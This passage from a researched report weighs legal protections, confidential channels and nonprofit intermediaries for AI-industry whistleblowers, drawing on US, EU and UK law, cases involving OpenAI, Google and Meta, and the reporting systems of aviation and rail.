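A competing House proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is a discussion draft from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It combines a section against retaliation with rules on audits, education and cybersecurity. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely resembles SB 53's, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. If the draft's whistleblower protections depend on that definition, they would not cover Nora's concern. Another section concerns the "federalization" of state laws on developing AI models, which could affect whether California workers keep SB 53's protections alongside the new ones.

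Sayidali and colleagues consider the Grassley bill the strongest of the proposals, though they welcome parts of the House draft. They work in the field they write about, and Koch's organisation, AIWI, would benefit if more workers felt able to speak. But the difference they describe is visible in the wording, since "substantial and specific danger" sets no minimum number of victims.

### The European Union

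The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which member states have written into their own laws, covers more kinds of people than most US statutes. It includes contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, former workers and job applicants. They can report to their employer or go straight to an authority. Once a worker shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another, justified reason. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified by the employer gets the same protection as someone who gave a name.

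Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that follows the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose. A worker must still have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns EU law, so danger alone does not qualify her for protection.

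In November 2025, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a tool for reporting possible breaches of the AI Act. A worker can send a report and documents in any official EU language without giving her name. She can then read updates and answer questions through a secure inbox while staying anonymous. The tool would suit a tester who thought her company had broken its duty to assess serious risks from a powerful model. National authorities are often the better recipients for reports about most workplace uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants.

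A worker in San Francisco could also write to the AI Office, because the AI Act applies to models sold in Europe, no matter where the developer is based. But the directive would probably not stop her employer from firing her if she has a Californian contract. A colleague in Dublin who sent the same report could have much stronger protection.

The directive protects a worker who makes information public in three main situations:

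- She reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time. An authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases.
- She reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible harm.
- She reasonably believes that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or had little chance of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

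An unanswered internal report is therefore not enough in the first situation. The tester in Dublin would also have to report to an authority, unless one of the other two situations applied.

These conditions also matter to someone who contacts a nonprofit, because the directive's preamble mentions civil society organisations together with the media as places where a person might make information public. If the tester sends AIWI the full result, her employer could argue that she first had to meet the conditions for public disclosure. If she asks AIWI only a general question without confidential details, her employer may have nothing to object to. The directive also protects people who help a reporter in confidence, but only in a work-related context, which covers a colleague more clearly than an outside charity.

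### What can a confidentiality agreement forbid?

An employer can generally forbid its staff to give source code, customer data or unpublished test results to outsiders. Nora probably agreed to such terms on her first day. Few people refuse to sign hiring paperwork, as LawAI points out. A broad agreement can keep a worker silent even if a court would not enforce it, because she would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

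A confidentiality agreement cannot stop a worker from going to the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. SEC Rule 21F-17 bans any action to impede such contact, including a threat to enforce an agreement. The SEC can fine a company for the wording of a clause even if the company never used it against anybody. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan's securities business agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients from approaching the SEC. The agency has also fined private companies. Later in 2024, lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC arguing that the company's agreements broke the agency's rules.

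Rule 21F-17 covers contact with the SEC, so it would not protect Nora if she sent the test to a journalist or to AIWI. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects. LawAI criticised the early draft for naming only rules and policies, and the final law added contracts. Another Californian law, the Silenced No More Act, which Ifeoma Ozoma helped to pass, stops employers from using agreements to hide harassment and discrimination, but it does not cover dangerous products.

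A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Someone who reveals one can face a lawsuit or criminal charges. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity under trade-secret law if they reveal one in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

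Nora could therefore discuss the test with a lawyer at Psst to report a suspected fraud. She would not have this immunity if she told a reporter or AIWI's staff, who are not acting as her lawyers. She might also lack it if she told a lawyer about a danger that she did not think was illegal. The immunity does not excuse breaking into a computer to get the information. Because it concerns trade-secret law, an employer may still try to sue for breach of contract.

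Even a worker who qualifies for the immunity may have to prove it in court. Timothy Loftus, an employee of the insurer Unum, took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. When Unum sued him, he asked the court to dismiss the trade-secret claim because of the immunity. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused, because the court did not yet have facts showing what was in the documents or how he planned to use them. This is another reason to speak to a lawyer before copying anything.

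### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

Some agreements forbid criticism as well as the disclosure of secrets. The one that Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI in 2024 would have barred even criticism based entirely on public facts. By refusing, he risked losing equity that he has said was about 85% of his family's wealth.

Whistleblower laws were a poor fit for his situation. He had already resigned, so the company was not threatening to fire him. He also wanted to speak generally about where AI development was heading, and he had no specific legal violation to report to an agency.

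After the terms became public, OpenAI released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the company's reversal to media coverage and write that the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. LawAI adds that the law did not change as a result, so another company could still offer its staff similar terms.

### Sofia Liguori and Google's clause

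Google faced a similar dispute in 2026 with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London who had worked on using AI to make electricity grids more efficient. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) recounts that she returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and urged her colleagues to discuss Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. A senior manager refused to put it on a meeting's agenda. Liguori says that when she posted links to news articles internally, the company deleted any that contained the word "genocide".

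In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. Liguori and more than 600 colleagues had signed a petition against such a deal. She decided to leave and resigned on 20 October. Her contract banned her from ever disparaging Google, but she criticised the company publicly. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to be fired, but that being sued by Google was a different kind of risk.

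She was one of two DeepMind researchers who resigned that month over military work. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that their departures led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it. Google also removed the restriction for new employees but left existing contracts unchanged.

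Breese credits Liguori with helping to force the change. The other researcher's resignation and the protests inside DeepMind probably mattered too, and their effects are hard to separate. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that researchers still want the company to amend the old agreements as well. They have a practical reason, because a future executive might change a policy on enforcement. A worker who signed the old contract would then have to argue in court that the earlier policy still bound Google.

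The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids such clauses to the extent that they stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. That can include information about danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. A worker can make the disclosure to her employer, a lawyer while seeking legal advice, certain regulators or, under stricter conditions, the press. But the Act would not necessarily cover general criticism of a company's military contracts, so a clause like Google's could still discourage a lot of lawful speech.

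### The companies' objections

Companies have a legitimate reason to worry about trade secrets. LawAI imagines that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could hire a rival's engineer to get the rival's secrets, and the engineer would be immune. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. An employee could also publish details of a dangerous capability, making it easier for criminals or hostile governments to copy.

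LawAI proposes letting workers report dangers to a government office or hotline that can handle secrets securely. The Grassley bill similarly limits who can receive such reports. Sending reports to an agency largely meets the objection that they could give a company's secrets to a rival, but it leaves out the nonprofits that many worried workers approach first.

Lawmakers could name an intermediary as a protected recipient. UK law does this with the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, a charity on the official list of bodies to which workers can report concerns about child welfare. An AI nonprofit would need to show that it could protect confidential information as securely as an agency. It would probably also have to accept some public oversight, and a few nonprofits might prefer to stay independent.

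Another objection is that employees could make unfounded reports. An AI company has thousands of staff who disagree about what is safe, and investigations take time from people who could be fixing real problems. Supporters reply that workers must have a reasonable belief, so a deliberate lie gets no protection. The standard also requires a "specific" danger, which excludes vague fears. Neither rule prevents honest mistakes. Nora could be reasonable but wrong about her test, and her company would still have to answer the agency's questions. A confidential report at least lets the company answer them before the public hears the accusation.

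Bullock and Arnold argue that these laws place little burden on companies, because an employer can comply by not retaliating. In mid-2025 they saw no substantial industry opposition to the Grassley bill. Some people who generally oppose AI regulation, including the investor Martin Casado, had reacted favourably to SB 53's whistleblower protections.

Employers may also fear that an underperforming worker will file a report to make herself harder to fire. Under section 1102.5, a worker must first show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The employer then has a defence if it can prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her even if she had not reported.

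In practice, a worker may find the first step difficult. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If a dispute like this reached court, the worker would need evidence about what her managers knew and why they acted, and the company would hold most of it.

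## Is there evidence that confidential channels work?

Before Nora trusts a confidential channel with her career, she may want to know whether such channels have worked for others. The answer depends on what she wants from one. A channel could bring out concerns that workers would otherwise keep to themselves, improve their reports (for example, by adding a second witness or catching a mistake), or protect them from retaliation. It could also lead a company to change its product, which is probably what Nora cares about most.

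Secrecy makes all of these hard to measure. To show that Psst's Safe produces more reports, a researcher would need to know how many depositors would otherwise have stayed silent. To judge whether the reports were better, the researcher would have to read them, but Psst's lawyers keep them confidential and AIWI deletes inactive conversations. Failures are also easier to see than successes. If a channel protects Nora perfectly, the public will never learn that she used it, but a worker whose employer identifies her may end up in court and in the news. If Nora's company fixes the chatbot, it has no reason to announce that a report prompted the fix.

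Government agencies can measure more because they run the investigations, whereas a nonprofit that helps a worker write to an agency may never learn what the agency did. Beri and Baker note that the SEC's whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, and that 47 people received awards in the 2024 financial year. But the SEC cannot know how many of the cases behind these penalties it would have found without a tip.

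### How many workers ask for help?

Psst received about 100 requests for help in its first year, Jennifer Gibson told GIJN, and 55 workers deposited reports in a trial version of the Safe. Gibson has mentioned one match, so at least 2 of the 55 depositors, or just under 4%, were matched. Callisto reported a 15% match rate in its two-year pilot. The comparison is a little unfair to Psst, because most of its users wanted a lawyer immediately rather than waiting for a match.

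Gibson hoped that Psst would receive "a couple of hundred" requests by the end of its second year and that more people would try the matching. That year ended in September 2026, but Psst does not appear to have published the figures.

The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers in every field, received 556 requests in 2025, up from 151 in 2024. It directly supported 79 people, up from 40, but the number supported per 100 requests fell from 26 to 14. It has since written that it received 420 requests in six months.

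These figures show that many people want help, but not whether the help did them any good. Requests can rise because a service has become better known, or because employers have started to treat whistleblowers worse.

### Microsoft's oil and gas contracts

Psst's first case concerned Microsoft's sales of AI to oil companies. Psst says it helped Holly Alpine, a former Microsoft employee, reveal the scale of these contracts. In September 2024 the journalist Karen Hao reported in The Atlantic that Microsoft was marketing AI to companies such as ExxonMobil and Chevron as a way to find and extract more oil and gas. Microsoft was also promoting AI as a tool against climate change.

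Microsoft has defended its work for energy companies, saying the move away from fossil fuels is complex and has to keep pace with the world's demand for energy. Some investors asked the company to report on the risks of selling AI for oil and gas production, but shareholders rejected the proposal in December 2024. Neither Psst nor GIJN says Microsoft ended any of the contracts.

The case therefore informed the public but had no obvious effect on what Microsoft sold. It also provides little evidence about whether Psst can protect a current employee, since Alpine had already left the company and used her own name. The Safe did not open until the following January, so the case did not involve matching.

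Psst has also helped three former employees of The Knot, a wedding website, who told The New Yorker about years of alleged fraud there. This is closer to the joint disclosure Psst's founders had in mind, though Psst does not say whether it introduced the three to one another.

### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig joined WhatsApp, which Meta owns, in September 2021 to work on security. He says a test he ran with Meta's central security team showed that about 1,500 engineers could take users' personal data without leaving a trace. CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* describes the warnings he says he gave executives over the next three years. He says he told them that WhatsApp had only 10 engineers working on security, when companies of a similar size usually had about 200. He also alleges that intruders were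 taking over about 100,000 users' accounts a day.

In November 2024 Baig sent a tip to the SEC and filed a retaliation complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that handles such complaints. In December he told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the tip. In February 2025 Meta told him it would include him in a round of performance-based layoffs, and his job ended in April.

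Psst advised Baig on his disclosures, took him on as a client and found him an employment lawyer who would bring his case at no cost to him. He sued Meta in September 2025. Baig had started warning his managers roughly three years before Psst existed, so it played no part in his first reports, but it helped him bring them before a court and the public.

WhatsApp denied retaliating against Baig and called the lawsuit "a familiar playbook" for employees who lose their jobs over poor performance. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reports that the two sides also disagree about what his job was. WhatsApp said he was a software engineering manager with several directors above him. Gibson, one of his lawyers, produced emails in which Meta employees called him head of security.

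OSHA had already dismissed Baig's complaint. It doubted that his belief that Meta had broken the relevant law was objectively reasonable, and it thought Meta's repeated concerns about his performance explained the company's treatment of him. Baig argues that those concerns were themselves retaliation. He says his supervisor, who had praised him three months earlier, first criticised his work three days after he first raised the security problems.

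In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed the former WhatsApp security head's retaliation lawsuit against Meta but allowed him to refile. According to Kim (2026), in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*, the judge found that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect his reports because they concerned cybersecurity, not internal accounting controls. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) adds that he had not alleged enough facts to show he had reported fraud. By late October he was on the fourth version of his complaint. According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, Meta was asking the court to dismiss it permanently, arguing he still had not shown that the managers responsible knew about his protected reports.

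The March ruling suggests that Nora should be careful about treating her concern as a securities matter. Baig had far more documents than she has and wrote to the SEC before he lost his job, but a judge found that he had not connected a technical problem to the law he relied on. The ruling did not settle whether WhatsApp was insecure.

### Two researchers who reported under pseudonyms

Baig's employer knew who he was throughout, so the case of Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge is a better test of whether an intermediary can protect a worker who stays in the job. DeFriez and Sevedge studied how people used Meta's virtual reality headsets and smart glasses, and came to believe that the company was suppressing research on risks to children.

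Whistleblower Aid represented DeFriez and Sevedge, who appeared as "Charlie" and "Delta" in a disclosure they and four others sent to Congress in May 2025. Two of their colleagues testified publicly at a Senate hearing that September, and dozens of news outlets covered the allegations. DeFriez and Sevedge stayed anonymous to the public and continued to help Senate staff.

Meta told DeFriez in January 2026 that it was ending his job, and dismissed Sevedge in May. In July, Grassley (2026) wrote to Meta's leaders about the dismissals and attached a letter from the two men's lawyers. The lawyers say each man had excellent reviews and was the only member of his team to lose his job at that time. Meta told DeFriez that it had eliminated his role in a reorganisation.

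The lawyers believe Meta worked out who their clients were. The Senate committee published the declarations the two men had given Congress, which described their roles and earlier complaints. The Washington Post quoted word for word from an internal message sent to DeFriez personally. Meta also kept records of who opened each file, and at least one of the documents carried a code identifying the employee who had accessed it. Meta's lawyers twice tried to get the names from a former colleague during legal proceedings. The first time, a court upheld his objection.

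This account comes from the two men's lawyers, and Grassley asked Meta to respond by 5 August. Meta might have dismissed DeFriez because it regarded him as a troublemaker, without knowing that he was Charlie. His manager reportedly told him after the September news coverage that human resources had been monitoring him for seven months because he had complained about censorship inside the company. If so, the monitoring began in about February 2025, before he sent anything to Congress.

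If the lawyers are right, the channel got the concerns heard but did badly at protecting the people who raised them. Their identities would have leaked through the contents of the disclosure, as in Ruth's case, and not through Whistleblower Aid's software or staff.

A court may also be unable to use a report that leaves out identifying details to protect its source. In a separate lawsuit about the privacy of WhatsApp messages, the plaintiffs relied on unnamed whistleblowers. Courthouse News reports that the judge wanted to know how the whistleblowers had learned what they alleged or, if they had not seen it themselves, why it was reliable. She dismissed the case but refused to punish the plaintiffs for bringing it, because Meta's evidence did not rule out the possibility that the whistleblowers were right.

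### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's 22 cases

For its April 2026 review, AIWI examined more than 70 cases related to AI safety and chose 6 named and 16 unnamed ones. The table shows what AIWI thinks the named whistleblowers achieved.

| Whistleblower | Company | Concern | What changed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company | Public scrutiny, and influence on later bills |
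| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Harm from the company's products that it had concealed | The EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act |
| Jack Poulson | Google | A censored search engine for China | Google ended the project |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Safety, including self-driving technology | A recall of 2 million vehicles, and federal investigations |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | An image generator that made violent and sexual pictures | New safety features |
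| Timnit Gebru | Google | Suppression of research on AI risks | An inquiry from Congress, and changes to Google's ethics teams |

AIWI found that the company changed something in all six cases. But people tend to remember whistleblowers who had an effect, so a list of well-known cases will leave out many who had none. It is also hard to say how much each person contributed. Haugen went public in autumn 2021, after the European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020 and the UK government had published a draft of its online safety law in May 2021. She may have changed the final versions, but both governments had already decided to legislate.

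The personal results were mixed. Three of the six have founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company where they raised concerns. Krupski won two legal cases against Tesla and received about £10,000, but he remains unemployed. AIWI could confirm that three of the six had legal support, though others may have had it without saying so.

Of the 16 disclosures by unnamed sources, six came from OpenAI and five from xAI. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers described sexual images of children that the company's Grok model had produced. The clearest official response followed the leak of a Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with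 children. Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation.

AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is now far outpacing public disclosure. It found 16 unnamed cases in about a year, compared with six named ones over several years, so the trend may be real. But AIWI chose which cases to publish and did not ask the companies to confirm the facts. Journalists, not nonprofit intermediaries, brought the 16 cases to the public. The cases are good evidence that insiders can get a story out without revealing their names to the public, but AIWI does not say whether a service like Psst helped any of these insiders first.

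### What can 30 famous whistleblowers show?

Beri and Baker looked for broader patterns in their random sample of 30 well-known cases. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each, using interviews and news reports to record 58 facts about the whistleblower, the organisation and what happened.

At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers (57%) suffered retaliation. The sources were unclear in three other cases, so the true figure for the sample could be as high as 67%. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unfairly, and whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half. A separate study that did not rely on famous cases also found the shift from internal to outside recipients, so that pattern is probably not just an accident of the sample.

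Only four people (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it: Chelsea Manning, who gave US military files to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner. Four cases are too few to estimate how often anonymity fails.

The 13% figure is also a poor guide to how many whistleblowers want anonymity, because anonymous whistleblowers may be less likely to become famous. Suppose 1,000 people report under their own names and 1,000 report anonymously. If 10% of the named reporters become famous but only 1.5% of the anonymous ones do, a list of famous cases will contain 100 named people and 15 anonymous ones. The anonymous share will be 13%, even though half the reporters were anonymous. Beri and Baker give this as one of the two best explanations for their result. The other is that whistleblowers are often under great stress and may not think clearly about how to protect themselves. GIJN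 reports that the vast majority of Psst's new clients want to stay anonymous.

The retaliation figures probably have the opposite bias. Dismissals and lawsuits get more news coverage than cases where a manager welcomes the report, so people who suffered retaliation are more likely to become famous. Nora therefore can't conclude that she has a 60% chance of retaliation. She also can't use these cases to estimate how much an intermediary would reduce her risk, because Beri and Baker did not compare people who had one with people who did not.

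### NASA's system for aviation workers

Aviation has much more experience with confidential reporting. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

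The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to receive the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. It works like this:

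1. The reporter describes what happened and gives her name and contact details on a separate part of the form.
2. Analysts, many of them former pilots or controllers, read the report and may phone her with questions.
3. NASA stamps the part with her name and returns it to her as proof that she made a report. It does not keep a copy.
4. The analysts remove the names of people and airlines. They usually reduce the date to a month and the time to a six-hour period, and may replace the airport's name with "ZZZ".
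5. NASA adds some of the reports to a public database and alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards.

A report therefore starts out confidential, so that NASA's analysts can clear up anything vague, and becomes anonymous once they have asked their questions.

FAA rules stop the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still on them. If the FAA learns about a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

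- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unfit to do her job.
- The FAA has not found her responsible for another violation in the past five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned about it.

NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year recently. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is the best evidence that a confidential channel can attract many reports and keep people's names secret for decades.

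It is harder to tell how much the system has improved safety. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too. NASA can warn the FAA about a hazard but cannot order anyone to fix it.

The reports also give a skewed picture of what goes wrong. NASA warns that they are voluntary and mostly unverified, and that nobody should use them to calculate how common a problem is. Airline pilots send most of them. Pilots have more to gain from filing within 10 days if they think a controller saw their mistake, so a rise in reports about one kind of mistake may mean only that controllers have become better at detecting it.

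### The UK's rail scheme

The UK rail industry has a smaller scheme that doesn't offer immunity. CIRAS, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System, began in Scotland in 1996 and spread across the national network after a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999. A worker worried about tired drivers, for example, can report the problem to CIRAS. Its staff remove anything that might identify her, send the concern to the company responsible and pass the company's reply back to her.

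CIRAS may be a closer model than NASA's system for someone like Nora, because its reporters often complain about how a company runs things rather than about their own mistakes. But the companies in CIRAS are members who pay for the scheme and agree to respond, while no AI company has to answer a letter from Psst or AIWI.

### The experiment in Bangladesh

An experiment that gives similar workers different ways to report can show what workers would have done without these schemes, which the schemes' own records cannot. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment with workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh.

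Researchers asked workers by phone whether their managers had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually. Some workers took an ordinary survey. The researchers told the others in advance that the survey would automatically record a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the workers said. If a manager accused one of these workers of complaining, she could plausibly reply that the computer had recorded the complaint at random.

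Suppose 1,000 workers answer and 50 say that a manager has harassed them. If the software also turns one in five of the other 950 answers into a complaint, it will record about 50 + 190 = 240 complaints. An analyst who knows the rate can work backwards to the number of real ones:

(240 − 0.2 × 1,000) ÷ 0.8 = 50

Because the software picks answers at random, the estimate will usually be within about 30 of the true number. But a manager who saw one worker's recorded complaint would know only that there was a 21% chance (50 in 240) that she had really made it.

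This protection made a large difference to what workers reported.

| Behaviour | Workers reporting it in the ordinary survey | Estimated share with deniability | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.9% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 6.7% | 271% |
| Threats | 9.9% | 14.4% | 45% |

Boudreau and colleagues also tried spending more time putting workers at ease and not collecting which team they belonged to. Both had much less effect than deniability. A promise to collect less information may not reassure a worker who cannot check whether the company is honoring that promise, while deniability protects her even if a manager sees her answers.

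The experiment took place at only one company, and the researchers could not check which workers had been harassed. The higher figures are probably closer to the truth, since workers had little reason to invent complaints, but some may have misunderstood the procedure. The researchers also asked everyone a direct question, whereas a worker who uses the Safe has to find it, decide that her concern is serious enough to report and write it down. The experiment measured what workers were willing to report, not whether managers behaved better afterwards.

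### Which findings apply to AI companies?

The finding most likely to apply to technology workers is that people speak more freely to someone who cannot punish them. The FAA could punish pilots, just as Nora's employer can punish her. NASA's record suggests that a separate organisation can earn workers' trust, but NASA had government funding, a formal agreement with the regulator and years to build a reputation, whereas Psst depends on donations and has had two years.

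The immunity that the FAA offers pilots would not protect AI workers in the same way. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence because it makes that decision. Nora does not need a licence to test chatbots. She fears being fired, and no AI regulator can promise her that this won't happen. Even a pilot's immunity covers only FAA penalties, not discipline by an airline. An AI company could copy part of the idea by promising not to punish staff who promptly report their own honest mistakes. That might encourage a tester to admit that she had run a test badly, but it would not help her accuse an executive of hiding the result.

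Removing names also protects reporters less at an AI company. US controllers handle about 45,000 flights a day, so a report that a crew flew at the wrong altitude one afternoon in May could fit many of them. Nora's report of a missing test fits one company and about five people. NASA could describe the altitude mistake in detail without exposing anyone, but an intermediary that removed every clue from Nora's report might leave only a general worry about chatbots.

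Commercial secrets cause a similar problem. Airlines fly similar aircraft under shared rules, and one airline can learn from another's mistake without gaining much of an advantage. An AI company may treat its test methods and results as trade secrets. A public database like NASA's would have to leave out many details other developers could learn from, unless the companies agreed to share them.

A survey can give workers deniability by turning some "no" answers into complaints at random. A large AI company could have an outside organisation ask all its staff this way whether they had seen somebody leave a worrying result out of a safety report, and get a useful estimate of how common this was. The survey would have to be run from outside because workers might not believe that their employer was really adding false complaints. The method would fail with Nora's five testers. If it turned one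 in five "no" answers into a complaint, there would be a 67% chance of at least one complaint even if none of them had seen anything wrong, and a 26% chance of two or more. It also cannot protect someone who needs to explain what happened, because software cannot convincingly invent a detailed account of a missing test.

Intermediaries could collect better evidence without publishing any workers' reports. Psst could ask depositors at the start whether they would have told anyone else, then ask them a year later whether they still had their jobs and whether the problem was still there. Some would not reply, and those who had suffered most might be the least willing to. But Nora would still learn more about her chances from the totals for a few hundred workers than from another famous case. Psst would need to publish those totals for groups large enough that no employer could recognise its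 own staff.

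## What does a worker give up by using an intermediary?

An intermediary may keep Nora's name private and give her good advice, but she would depend on people who have their own rules, workloads and aims. Her concern might also reach the company later than if she raised it herself, and in a form that is easier to dismiss.

### Control over the report

Psst tells depositors that they are "in the driver's seat at all times" and can walk away whenever they like. AIWI promises not to act without a worker's consent. These promises cover only the organisations' own actions. Once Nora agrees to send her report to a regulator or a journalist, neither she nor Psst can take it back.

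A match brings in a second person, who may have different plans. Applied Social Media Lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows* mentions several types of user that Psst identified in its research, including the "Cautious Collaborator" and the "Determined Activist". Suppose Nora wants the company to correct its safety report quietly, but her match, Omar, wants to tell a newspaper. Psst lets each of them decide separately, so neither can stop the other. If Omar goes ahead, the company may question all five testers, and Nora will share the risk of a disclosure she opposed. Psst does not say how its lawyers would handle such a disagreement.

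If one lawyer represented both Nora and Omar, their disagreement could force the lawyer to drop one or both of them when they most needed advice. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted with changes, restrict lawyers from representing clients whose interests conflict.

A lawyer can also sometimes act against a client's wishes. The Model Rules allow lawyers to reveal a client's confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. New York has a similar exception. California's is narrower because it covers only crimes likely to cause such harm, and the lawyer must first try to persuade the client to act, if that is reasonable. A New York lawyer who was convinced that the chatbot was about to cause someone's death might be free to warn others without Nora's consent.

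### The cost of waiting

Delays add up when a worker approaches one organisation after another, as AIWI generally recommends. Suppose Nora spends three weeks getting an answer from Third Opinion, as Tom did, then waits two weeks for Whistleblower Aid to turn her down and a month for the Government Accountability Project to review her application. After about nine weeks, she still may not have a lawyer.

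If 100,000 people a day have long conversations with the chatbot about medicines, and one in 10,000 of them gets dangerous advice, about 630 people will get it during those nine weeks. A delay can matter even more before a release. If Nora had found the problem a week before the launch, a five-day wait for a lawyer would have left her two days to act.

The intermediaries do have faster options. In urgent cases, AIWI suggests approaching several organisations at once and telling each about the others. Psst has a Signal contact, and AIWI says LASST moves quickly when a case is urgent. AIWI's profile of Psst, titled *Psst*, advises workers to get in touch as early as possible, because that makes it easier to reduce the risks. This advice helps someone who has worried about a product for months, but not someone who discovers a flaw the night before its release.

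### Credibility

An unnamed source is harder to question. Sandrine Rigaud, an investigative journalist, said in a webinar that it was easier to check facts with a source like Mark MacGann, who was ready to help reporters understand and verify his documents. According to GIJN, she also warned that AI makes it easier to forge hacked material convincingly. An editor who received Nora's test result from a stranger might also doubt that it was genuine.

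The company could also misread Nora's report. Suppose it had left three tests out of its safety report, and a regulator asked about "a missing test". The company might honestly explain that it had dropped one because of a software fault, without realising that Nora meant another. She could quickly correct the mistake in person, but through a lawyer she could do so only if the regulator passed on the company's answer, and each detail she added would help the company identify her.

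Intermediaries try to make reports stronger before anyone else sees them. Psst checks a worker's story and helps gather the right documents. Amber Scorah told CJR that Psst brings a story to a journalist when it is "a little bit farther along than just another tip".

Combining several people's evidence can also create mistakes. Psst's *Re-inventing whistleblowing as collective action*, a funding proposal from before the Safe opened, describes the founders' plan to assemble "complete stories" from different workers' fragments. Nora might report the missing test while somebody in communications reports that a manager deleted several pages from the safety report. Together, these look like a cover-up, but the manager may have deleted unrelated pages to save space. Someone would need to check the connection between the two reports as carefully as the reports themselves.

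A company that can't question a source may instead question the motives of the organisation that passed on the report. Several intermediaries also campaign on AI, which may give the company some basis for doing so.

### Who funds the intermediaries?

Psst's proposal lists $400,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Fund and $16,000 from individuals, so 96% of its start-up money came from one grant. The founders declined to tell CJR who the individuals were. The community fund manages charitable money for many donors, who can recommend grants, so its name may not show who chose to support Psst.

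The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has backed two of the other organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $251,000 for AIWI, under its former name OAISIS, and $150,000 for LASST. Some of these recommendations may not have become grants. The announcement also lists $548,000 for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, about $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo runs, and $783,000 for a centre that supports AI journalism. A worker could therefore deal with an intermediary, an evaluator and a reporter who all rely partly on the same donor.

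Tallinn also has views about what should happen to AI companies. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists speed limits, veto committees and off-switches among his funding priorities. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. An OpenAI employee might worry that an organisation he funds is hostile to their employer, and someone at Anthropic might worry that it is too friendly to the company. Nothing suggests that Tallinn has seen a worker's report or influenced a case.

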